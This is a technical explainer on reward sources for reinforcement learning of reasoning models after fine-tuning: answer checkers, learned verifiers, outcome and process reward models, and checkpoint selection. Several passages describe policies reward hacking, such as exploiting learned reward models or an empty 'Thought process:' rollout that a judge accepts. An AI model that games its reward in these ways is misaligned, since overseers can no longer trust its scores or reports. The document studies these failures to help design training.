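# Learned reward models in reinforcement learning for reasoning models after supervised fine-tuning

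## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the kinds of reward

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers commonly make one from an existing language model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, something scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning starts from a saved state of the model after SFT, called a checkpoint. During this stage, the model is called the policy, and each complete answer it samples for a problem is called a rollout.

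Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning requires a way to score the model's sampled solutions. A short program can compare the final answer with a known one. This takes little compute and is fairly hard to fool, but it ignores the working. A learned reward model can also take the working into account, though it sometimes misjudges that working. Most of the controlled evidence on how much this choice affects the finished model's accuracy comes from mathematics and from models with about 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

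### What each stage optimizes

An SFT example pairs a problem $x$ with a worked solution $y$, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. SFT adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimize

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the solution's next token, given the problem and the solution so far. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on the exact text of the solution. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps. Read as an average per token, that is a rise in the typical probability of the right token from about 28% to about 74%. Every token of every solution contributes to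 this signal, and SFT is correspondingly stable and cheap.

Reinforcement learning has no solution to copy. It maximizes the average reward of text that the policy itself produces:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)],$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the score of rollout $y$ on problem $x$. The policy can therefore pick up a method that no demonstration contained, provided it stumbles on that method while sampling and the reward recognizes the result as good.

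SFT usually comes first because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. In Verma's first reinforcement learning run, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet make a passable attempt at the task. Even when reinforcement learning works, it may mostly improve reliability. When Verma later measured its effect on small models, first-attempt accuracy had risen by about two points, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries had fallen by about three.

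The SFT checkpoint supplies the policy's starting parameters, and it often has a second job. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard setup, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning as a reference, and penalize the policy for drifting away from it. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and with the penalty the objective becomes

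$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3. The log ratio is 0.69, so with $\beta = 0.04$ the penalty for that token reduces the reward by about 0.03. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm described below, uses this value of $\beta$ with a slightly different estimate of the divergence that cannot be negative.

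The usual reason for the penalty is to stop the policy from over-optimizing a trained reward model. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that as the policy changes, its text becomes less like the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. A program that compares final answers is not trained on data, so the case for the penalty is weaker there. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which rewards correctness alone, omits the penalty to encourage exploration. The reference model can also change during a run. In an iterative version of the *DeepSeekMath* procedure, each round takes the current policy as its new reference, so the SFT model is the reference only in the first round.

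### From scores to updates

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, samples rollouts, scores them and changes the policy in small steps. It caps how much an update can gain by changing any one token's probability. It also trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward, and reinforces text that earns more than predicted.

The value function is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, keeps the cap and drops the second network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same problem and uses the group's own average as the baseline. If the rollouts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

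$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely.

If only the first of four rollouts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The correct rollout gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$ gives +1.5 and −0.5.) If three rollouts are correct and one is wrong, each correct one gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so in both cases the rollout with the rarer outcome is reinforced or discouraged most strongly.

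In the basic version, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. A mistake in the middle of the correct rollout gets +1.73, and a sound first step in a wrong rollout gets −0.58. This is the main problem that step-by-step rewards are meant to solve.

Under a correctness-only reward, a group of rollouts that all succeed or all fail produces no update, because every reward equals the mean and so every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that if $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the update on that problem equals a contrast between the correct and incorrect rollouts, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For a group of four, that multiplier is 0.5 when two are correct, 0.43 when one is, and zero when none or all are.

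Groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, and so give no learning signal, are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ rollouts get the same result is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts, the chance is less than 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time, but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick put the overall rate at 44% for groups of eight across the 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a dataset that records how often a model solved each problem. Some developers discard these groups. *Reasoning Curriculum*, for example, keeps only groups with both right and wrong answers.

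A trained model that gives graded scores would break the ties. If four wrong rollouts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so the policy can learn from them. But scores of 0.19, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.21 give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale. GRPO therefore amplifies small differences between scores even when they are noise.

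In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The training used GRPO with a trained reward model and 64 rollouts per question.

### The thinking trace and the final response

Current reasoning models produce a thinking trace followed by a final response. The trace is long and loosely organized, and in it the model may try an approach, reconsider it and go back. The final response is a short, orderly solution for the user. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model to use this format, with one reward for a correct answer and another for enclosing the thinking between a pair of tags.

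A reward model can score the thinking trace, the final response or both. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, point out that most existing step-scoring models were trained on final responses. Thinking traces branch and revise earlier assumptions, and their adjacent steps are often poorly connected, so they differ from the polished solutions these models were trained on.

One small example can illustrate all the reward sources. The problem is to write 16/64 in lowest terms, and the reference answer is 1/4. The thinking trace contains the option of halving both numbers repeatedly, a quicker method of crossing out the 6s, and a check that 1/4 is right because 16 × 4 = 64. The policy's final response has three steps: (1) the digit 6 appears in both numbers; (2) cancel the 6s, leaving 1/4; (3) the answer is 1/4. The answer is correct, but the second step is invalid because the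 same method would turn 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3.

### One solution under each reward source

The sources differ first of all in their inputs.

| Reward source | Input | Reference answer at scoring time? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Final answer, or a program to run | Yes, or a set of tests | Usually 0 or 1 |
| Learned verifier | Problem and final answer, sometimes the whole solution | Usually | A verdict or a probability |
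| Outcome reward model (ORM) | Problem and whole solution | No | One score |
| Process reward model (PRM) | Problem and solution, divided into steps | No | One score per step |
| Trajectory score | Problem, thinking trace and final response | No | One score, often built from step scores and an overall score |

An answer checker extracts "1/4" from the response, compares it with the reference and returns 1, regardless of the cancelled digits. This kind of reward is also called rule-based reward or verifiable reward. For programming problems, the rule is to run the code against tests. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek relied on such rules for reasoning in its R1 model and added learned preference rewards only in the last stage of training, for helpfulness and safety.

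If the response had ended with the words "one quarter", a simple checker could have returned 0 for a right answer. A learned verifier is a model that judges whether the two answers mean the same thing, and a competent one would return 1. Other learned verifiers judge whether a solution is correct without any reference, which makes them hard to tell apart from an ORM. The meaning of "verifier" also varies between papers. Bay and Yearick use it for the answer checker, and Pan and colleagues use it as another name for the ORM.

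An ORM gives the whole solution one score for how likely it is to be correct. Developers typically train it on solutions labelled by whether the final answer was right, so it might well give this one 0.9 (the scores from trained models in this example are invented). The training labels depend on reference answers, but the ORM doesn't need them when it scores, so it can grade problems that have none.

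Pan and colleagues distinguish several ways to get a score from a reward model. One adds a small output layer that turns the language model's internal state into a single score. Another asks the model whether the response is correct and uses the probability of the token "yes" as the score. A third has the model write a critique, which gives readers the reasons for the judgement but requires generating a whole text for every rollout. The same designs can also score individual steps.

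A PRM divides the response at blank lines or step numbers and scores each piece. If it gives the three steps 0.98, 0.05 and 0.90, it has detected the bad cancellation, but the policy's reward depends on how the developer combines the scores. Averaging them gives 0.64, which suggests a middling solution, while taking the lowest gives 0.05, which marks the solution as failed. The 0.90 on the last step reflects a known weakness. Pan and colleagues note that a scorer trained to classify each step on its own may rate later steps highly even though they rest on an earlier mistake.

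PRMs also differ in what their step scores mean. Some estimate whether the reasoning so far is valid, while others estimate the chance that a solution continued from this point will reach the right answer. The invalid cancellation already gives the policy the correct answer, 1/4, so a PRM of the second kind would score that step close to 1. What a PRM learns to estimate depends on how its developers label the steps, so two PRMs can give the same step opposite scores.

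Step scores also let an update make tokens in some parts of a rollout more likely and tokens in other parts less likely, which a single score per rollout cannot do. The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* normalizes each step score against all the step scores in the group, then sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and the steps after it.

A trajectory score covers the thinking trace as well. Zou and colleagues compute theirs as

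$$\hat r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r_t + \alpha\, \hat r_{\text{final}},$$

the average of the scores for the $T$ thinking steps plus a weighted score for the whole. With an average step score of 0.7, an overall score of 0.9 and $\alpha = 1$, the 16/64 rollout gets 1.6. Their step scores combine an expert model's opinion of each step's logic with measures of how well the step fits its predecessor and the final response.

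To set targets for the overall score, an expert model extracts the general strategy from the output, and another model uses that strategy to attempt the same problem several times. The target is the fraction of those attempts that are correct. This rewards strategies that work when another model carries them out, but it would not catch the digit trick, because "cancel the shared digit" yields 1/4 on this problem every time and the strategy is never tested on 13/39, where it fails.

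Developers can combine sources in a composite reward, which mixes the answer checker's result with a reward model's score so that both the policy's reasoning and its final answer count towards the reward.

### The benchmarks

Most comparisons of reward sources report accuracy on the same few test sets. MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems of varying difficulty. AIME24 has the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students. Zou and colleagues count 15 problems in AIME25, which is one of the two exam papers set in 2025, while studies that use both have 30. GPQA-Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions and is often the only test outside mathematics.

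One more correct answer raises the score by 0.2 points on MATH500 and 0.5 on GPQA-Diamond, but by 3.3 on a 30-problem AIME and 6.7 on a 15-problem one, so an AIME gain that looks large may come from one or two lucky answers.

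## Preparing the fine-tuned checkpoint for reinforcement learning

Several controlled experiments suggest that the SFT checkpoint with the highest accuracy, the usual starting point for reinforcement learning, is often the wrong choice. Reinforcement learning builds on what the checkpoint already does some of the time, so the checkpoint should write answers in a format the reward function can parse, reason at enough length to notice and fix mistakes, and solve many different problems at least occasionally.

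### What reinforcement learning can reach

The KL-penalized objective makes this dependence exact. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as the goal of most post-training. With the SFT checkpoint as the reference, the policy that maximizes this goal is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

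where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the goal becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy affects only the KL term, which costs nothing when $\pi = \pi^*$.

A solution with zero probability under the SFT policy therefore keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. A language model gives every token some probability, though, and with $\beta = 0.04$ and a reward of 1, the exponential is about 72 billion, so the formula would raise even a one-in-a-million solution to near certainty. In practice, the limit is how often the policy samples a correct solution during training. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight rollouts contains a success only 0.8% of the time, and the problem has to come up about 125 times, on average, before GRPO learns anything from it. Kolekar, Genc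 and colleagues (2026) report this problem with advertising agents at Amazon in *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL*. Reinforcement learning straight from the base model (the model before SFT) collapsed on long tasks because nearly every rollout failed.

The formula also implies that two solutions with the same reward keep their relative probability. Suppose the SFT policy reduces 16/64 by cancelling the 6s nine times as often as by repeated halving. An answer checker gives both methods a reward of 1, so the ratio stays at nine to one. If a reward model scores halving 0.1 higher, the odds shift towards it by a factor of $\exp(0.1/0.04) \approx 12$, and halving becomes the more common method. But the reward model can only do this if the SFT policy still produces halving often enough for RL to sample it.

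Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested this with an invented arithmetic in which symbols stand for numbers. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on forward solutions, backward solutions or an even mixture, and all three checkpoints reached about 80% accuracy. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then raised the mixed checkpoint's accuracy to at least 95% in every run, while the forward-only checkpoint levelled off near 60% and the backward-only one near 50%. The mixed policy had learned which method suited which problem, and no new method appeared in any run.

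### Output form and long reasoning

Teaching a model the form of an answer takes very little data. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, trained OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They mostly report pass@2, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in two tries. GRPO alone reached 35.00%, and SFT on correct GSM8K solutions followed by GRPO reached 60.71%. SFT on just eight three-line examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, followed by GRPO reached 69.30%. These examples showed the model where to put its reasoning and how to mark its answer, but taught it no useful arithmetic.

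The same researchers made 360 corrupted versions of the GSM8K solutions, with six kinds of error in 10% to 100% of the examples. When all the examples were corrupted, accuracy after SFT averaged 13.80%, compared with 43.61% for clean data. After GRPO with a correct answer checker, average accuracy at every level of corruption was within half a percentage point of the clean result. Across all 361 checkpoints, the correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO was close to zero.

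That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because even the worst corrupted checkpoint finished only 1.83 points below the clean one, leaving little variation in final accuracy to predict. All the checkpoints also learned the same format from the same amount of data. The experiment shows that errors in the SFT reasoning did little lasting harm to a small model on easy problems.

It also shows that GRPO needs few successes. One checkpoint's success rate had fallen to about 0.04% after SFT but still recovered. At that rate, the 320,000 rollouts in a run would include roughly 64 correct answers even if the policy never improved.

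SFT's advantage over GRPO alone may come partly from better formatting. The evaluator accepted only answers in an exact format, and the GRPO-only policy wrote poorly formatted traces. With 32 tries per problem, GRPO alone reached 80.1%, and running SFT first added less than ten points. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes similar trouble in larger models, where reinforcement learning without SFT was slow and produced unstructured answers that mixed languages. A first round of SFT fixed these problems.

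Long reasoning takes more data to teach. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong et al., 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on correct long solutions, from a teacher model that checks its work and backtracks, and on correct short solutions from another teacher. Accuracy on MATH500 levelled off below 55% with the short solutions, but passed 70% with the long ones and was still rising at 3.5 billion training tokens. Reinforcement learning with an answer checker then added more than three points to the checkpoints trained on long solutions and almost nothing to the others.

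The two teachers differ in more than length, and a second experiment suggests that length alone is not enough to prepare a checkpoint well. Yeo and colleagues built artificial long traces by prompting models for separate parts of the reasoning, such as breaking a problem down or reflecting on a step, and joining the results. They trained one checkpoint on about 200,000 of these traces and another on about 200,000 traces from a model that reasons at length without such prompting. Reinforcement learning raised the first checkpoint from 48.2% to 52.4% on MATH500, and the second from 54.1% to 59.4%. On TheoremQA, a test outside the training problems, the first stayed at 21.0% while the second rose from 21.8% to 25.2%.

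Traces can also be too long. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that accuracy rises and then falls with length, and that the best length rises with problem difficulty and falls with model capability. In some of Yeo and colleagues' runs, the policy's answers grew until they exceeded the 16,000-token limit, and accuracy fell. A checkpoint that already writes close to the limit leaves little room for this growth.

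### Why accuracy after SFT misleads

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU hours, to find out which fine-tuned checkpoints perform best after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-base, varying the number and choice of SFT examples and the number of epochs (passes through the data) for each model. They then applied GRPO with an answer checker and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. They ran reinforcement learning at least four times for each recipe and reported the best result.

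In one set of Llama checkpoints, those with higher accuracy after SFT tended to have higher final accuracy, but accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in final accuracy ($R^2 = 0.43$).

Repeating examples during SFT was one reason that higher accuracy after SFT did not always lead to higher accuracy after GRPO. When Mistral was trained on the same examples repeatedly, its accuracy after SFT kept improving for four epochs, but its accuracy after GRPO stopped improving after two. For Qwen3, more epochs of SFT raised accuracy before GRPO and lowered it afterwards. It is therefore a mistake to continue SFT until accuracy before GRPO peaks, but a little repetition was useful. In most experiments, two epochs on half of the examples gave higher accuracy than one epoch on all of them, both before and after GRPO.

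Another cause was training on the shortest solutions, which quickly raised accuracy after SFT but often gave a worse final result than training on solutions of varied length. Kang and colleagues argue that short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them easily and gains little from them.

They propose two better predictors. One is held-out loss, the SFT loss on solutions kept out of training. As epochs accumulate, this loss eventually rises even while accuracy improves, a sign that the model is memorizing its examples. The other is pass@k for a large k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. With $n$ sampled answers, of which $c$ are correct, the estimate for one problem is

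$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Two correct answers out of 256 give a pass@1 of 0.8% but a pass@64 of 44%.

Two checkpoints can have the same accuracy but very different pass@64 scores. If one always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half of the time, both have 50% accuracy, but their pass@64 scores are 50% and almost 100%. Only the second checkpoint gives GRPO groups with both correct and incorrect answers to learn from.

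The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the checkpoints matched their final ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Accuracy (pass@1) | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
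| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss has no score in the last two rows because checkpoints trained on different datasets have no fair common test set. Predicting the checkpoints' final accuracy is harder than predicting their order. For Mistral with varying examples and epochs, pass@64 gave an $R^2$ of only 0.57, with a standard error of 0.32.

Pass@k is also less dependable when the SFT loss function changes. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on logic puzzles after SFT with different loss functions and found that the ranking by large-k pass@k did not always match the final ranking. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the loss function that gave the best accuracy after SFT gave the worst after reinforcement learning.

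Their method, PEAR, gives a token less weight if the model being trained (the student) would be unlikely to produce the rest of the demonstration. In the token-level version, each later token contributes a ratio, the student's probability for that token divided by the probability under the model that wrote the data (the teacher), and the weight is the product of these ratios. If two tokens follow, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 under the student and 0.9 and 0.8 under the teacher, the weight is 0.12/0.72, or about 0.17. The aim is to train less on text that the student will rarely produce when it samples for itself. In the largest reported gain on the puzzles, pass@1 after reinforcement learning was 38.3% with PEAR, compared with 13.1% with standard SFT.

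Overtrained checkpoints can have other hidden faults. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model worked from the epoch 8 checkpoint but failed from the epoch 16 checkpoint, although the later one had higher pass@1. For the later checkpoint, the token probabilities computed by the sampling and training software differed about five times as much, which makes updates unreliable.

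Another warning sign is low entropy, meaning the policy concentrates its probability on a few next tokens and seldom tries others. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that links poor GRPO results to a loss of output diversity in overtrained checkpoints and recommends checking entropy first. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) changes SFT to keep entropy up and reports that the result after GRPO rose from 53.7% to 58.7%.

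### Selecting solutions that differ

A more direct way to get a varied policy is to train it on varied solutions. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) introduces a selector for this that needs no model. The selector uses fixed rules to label the steps in each correct solution and represents their frequency, position and order as a vector. It then groups solutions with similar vectors and gives each group a share of the solutions to be selected. Within a group, it repeatedly adds the solution farthest from those already chosen.

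Researchers fine-tuned OLMo3-7B separately on two equally large sets of solutions from the same pool, one diverse and one made up of very similar solutions. Both sets used puzzles with checkable answers, and both models then received the same GRPO training. On types of puzzle that SFT had not included, the model trained on diverse solutions scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8. Over the whole test, it solved 1,133 problems that the other missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. These results come from single runs.

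Part of such an advantage could come from using several teacher models, so they repeated the experiment on mathematics problems with one teacher. With a Qwen3-4B-Base student, diverse solutions raised average pass@8 across ten competition benchmarks by 3.39 to 6.17 points, depending on the size of the SFT set.

The likely reason is that more problems get both right and wrong answers. Before reinforcement learning, Zhang, Wu and Li sampled eight answers to each of 64 mathematics problems. The OLMo3-7B checkpoint trained on diverse solutions gave both right and wrong answers to 35 problems (54.7%), compared with 30 (46.9%) for the one trained on similar solutions, even though its average accuracy was slightly lower. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only five problems.

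A deliberately uniform dataset is also a weak baseline. Comparisons with other ways of selecting data matter more to a developer, and there the gains were smaller. On three public collections of solutions, the selector's average score was higher than that of all five alternatives in every comparison, by 1.2% to 10.8% in relative terms. The alternatives were random choice, a simpler rule using the same fingerprints, and selection for variety in wording, embeddings (a model's numerical summaries of a text) or gradients (the parameter changes that each solution would cause). The embedding and gradient methods ran every candidate through a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model and took 64 to 232 GPU-hours. The fingerprint method processed about 2.1 million solutions in three hours on one CPU machine.

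None of the five alternatives ranked solutions by a reward model's score or a judge model's rating. The results therefore don't show whether diversity is a better criterion than scores from a PRM such as ReasonFlux-PRM or Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which developers also use to select SFT data.

### Whether SFT should come first

Some developers replace separate SFT and reinforcement learning stages with mixed-policy methods, which learn from demonstrations and the policy's own rollouts in a single process. Several papers reported that these methods beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that many of those comparisons relied on faulty SFT baselines.

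The main fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software splits a batch into small pieces and adds up their gradients before each update. In one configuration, DeepSpeed passed on only the gradient from the first piece and silently dropped the rest. A second fault, in the OpenRLHF framework, averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results. If one piece had 100 tokens and another had 900, each token in the short piece counted nine times as much as a token in the long one. Fixing both faults raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT from 48.3% to 54.0% on one set of benchmarks, and nearly all of the gain came from the DeepSpeed fix.

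On six mathematics benchmarks, the corrected SFT checkpoint averaged 52.2%, and reinforcement learning raised the average to 57.0%. The best reported average for a mixed-policy method was 53.2%. With Llama-3.1-8B, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 43.7%, compared with 21.5% for the best mixed-policy method. Most of the mixed-policy figures come from the original papers. Limozin and colleagues reran two of the methods once each and got lower averages than the published ones. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the best mixed-policy method still scored higher than SFT followed by reinforcement learning, 62.5% to 59.9%. The corrected results remove most of the evidence that mixed-policy methods are better at mathematics, but they do not test reinforcement learning without SFT.

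Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and saved it at many points during pre-training. They then applied SFT, GRPO, or SFT followed by GRPO to each saved model. On GSM8K, once the model had been trained on 10 billion tokens, GRPO alone matched SFT followed by GRPO. GRPO alone also raised pass@32, which fell when GRPO followed SFT. SFT lowered scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while GRPO left them nearly unchanged.

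On the harder MATH problems, however, GRPO alone did worse than SFT until the experimenters added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pre-training. The number of solutions per problem in the SFT data also mattered. The main comparison used one, but with about 23, SFT followed by GRPO gave the best pass@1, and SFT alone gave the best pass@8 and pass@32.

Misra and colleagues also used a 1-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, but found that GRPO alone performed far worse. Formatting is the most likely reason the two results differ. Bansal and colleagues' reward included a term for correct format, so their policy could learn the format without SFT.

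The remaining disagreement probably reflects differences in what the base models could already do. Llama-3.1-8B had seen little mathematical reasoning in pre-training. After SFT, it began reinforcement learning with about 60% of the maximum reward, whereas mixed-policy methods started near zero and improved slowly. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, repeated SFT lowered Qwen3-4B's final accuracy. Yu and colleagues describe the same pattern in models that work with images and text, where one study found that SFT helps reinforcement learning when the base model is weak but can harm it when the model is strong.

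### Choosing a checkpoint

Kolekar and colleagues test whether reinforcement learning is worth running by sampling eight rollouts per problem from the SFT checkpoint and measuring how far the best reward exceeds the average. If this headroom is below 0.10 and at least 80% of the teacher's demonstrations are valid, they stop at SFT. This test, together with rules for the other cases, correctly predicted the course of training for 15 of 18 features of their advertising agents.

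A noisy reward model can inflate the gap between the best and average scores. If eight answers are equally good and the scoring errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.07, the best score will still exceed the average by about 0.10.

The evidence supports the following procedure, at least for small models and mathematics:

1. Save a checkpoint after every epoch, and keep the base model as a candidate. Check that the SFT loss fell smoothly. Verma recommends SFT as a cheap test of the data and training code, because a fault can stay hidden for hundreds of steps in the noise of reinforcement learning.
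2. Sample at least 64 answers per problem on problems outside both the SFT data and the public benchmarks, whose answers the model may have memorized. Reject checkpoints that often break the answer format or run out of tokens.
3. Among checkpoints trained on the same data, drop any that has both lower accuracy and higher held-out loss than another.
4. Rank the rest by pass@64, and trust the ranking less if the checkpoints used different SFT loss functions.
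5. Sample groups of rollouts on the reinforcement learning problems, using the intended reward and group size, and count the groups with mixed results. If most groups fail entirely, use easier problems or more SFT. If most succeed entirely, use harder problems.
6. Start short reinforcement learning runs from the best two or three checkpoints, and discard any whose reward stays at zero or whose entropy collapses. Do not pick the winner by early speed, because the checkpoint that improves fastest at first may not finish highest.

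## Choosing an answer checker, a learned verifier or a reward model

After choosing a checkpoint, the developer needs a way to score its rollouts, and the choice depends largely on the task. If each problem has one exact answer, a program can compare the policy's answer with it. If a correct answer can take many forms, a program will reject some correct answers, and a learned verifier can accept some of those. A proof has no short answer to compare, so a model usually has to judge the proof itself. Relying more on a trained model's judgement lets the reward cover more tasks but also gives the policy more ways to exploit it.

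### False negatives and false positives

A false negative is a correct rollout that the reward source scores as wrong. A false positive is a wrong rollout that it scores as correct. If both errors struck at random, they would do similar harm. With a false negative rate of $f_n$ and a false positive rate of $f_p$, a correct rollout earns $1 - f_n$ on average and a wrong one earns $f_p$, so the difference that drives learning is

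$$1 - f_n - f_p.$$

Rates of 14% and 1% leave a difference of 0.85. Learning would be somewhat slower, but in the right direction.

The two kinds of error affect training differently because real errors follow patterns. Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct, but the checker rejects one because it gives "180 minutes" where the reference has "3 hours". Two rollouts earn 1 and six earn 0, so the rejected rollout gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the wrong ones. If it had been the only correct rollout, the group would have produced no update. The damage here is limited because the policy still learns from the other correct rollouts, including which answer formats the checker accepts. The worst cases are problems whose reference answer has an awkward form, because the checker may reject every correct rollout, and the problem then contributes nothing.

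False positives can become more common during training. Suppose a policy solves 30% of its problems, and one rollout in a thousand consists only of the words "Thought process:", which a judge model accepts 67% of the time. These errors add less than 0.1 percentage points to the judge's overall error rate, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss them. But the empty rollout receives an average reward of 0.67, while a real attempt receives 0.30. Each time the policy samples the empty rollout, GRPO will tend to make it more likely, until it displaces real solutions.

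### Exact answers

The best-known argument for answer checkers comes from DeepSeek-R1. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used no trained outcome or step reward model for reasoning tasks. They had found that policies exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining the reward model to keep up takes a lot of computing power and complicates training. R1-Zero, which had no SFT, trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on AIME24 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

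The paper's supplement gives three reasons for rejecting PRMs. First, it is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, the policy learns to exploit the PRM, which then needs retraining. The DeepSeek team found PRMs good at picking the best of several finished answers, but their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was small relative to the extra computation.

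The supplement reports unsuccessful attempts without giving scores that would allow a comparison, and it cautions that such methods may still work. The case against PRMs is strongest for very long runs on very large models, like DeepSeek's, because a long run gives the policy more time to find the PRM's weaknesses. The case is weaker for a run of a few hundred steps on a 7-billion-parameter model.

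DeepSeek-R1's second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, and Guo and colleagues added general instruction data and rewards from trained preference models only in the last 400. One reward model scored helpfulness from the final response alone, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. Another scored safety from the whole output, including the thinking trace.

The team kept this phase short because longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. In an example in the supplement, the helpfulness score climbed over about 700 steps while the policy's success on Codeforces programming problems fell. In the finished model, the second stage raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 62.1 to 87.6, while AIME24 accuracy rose only slightly, from 78.1% to 79.8%.

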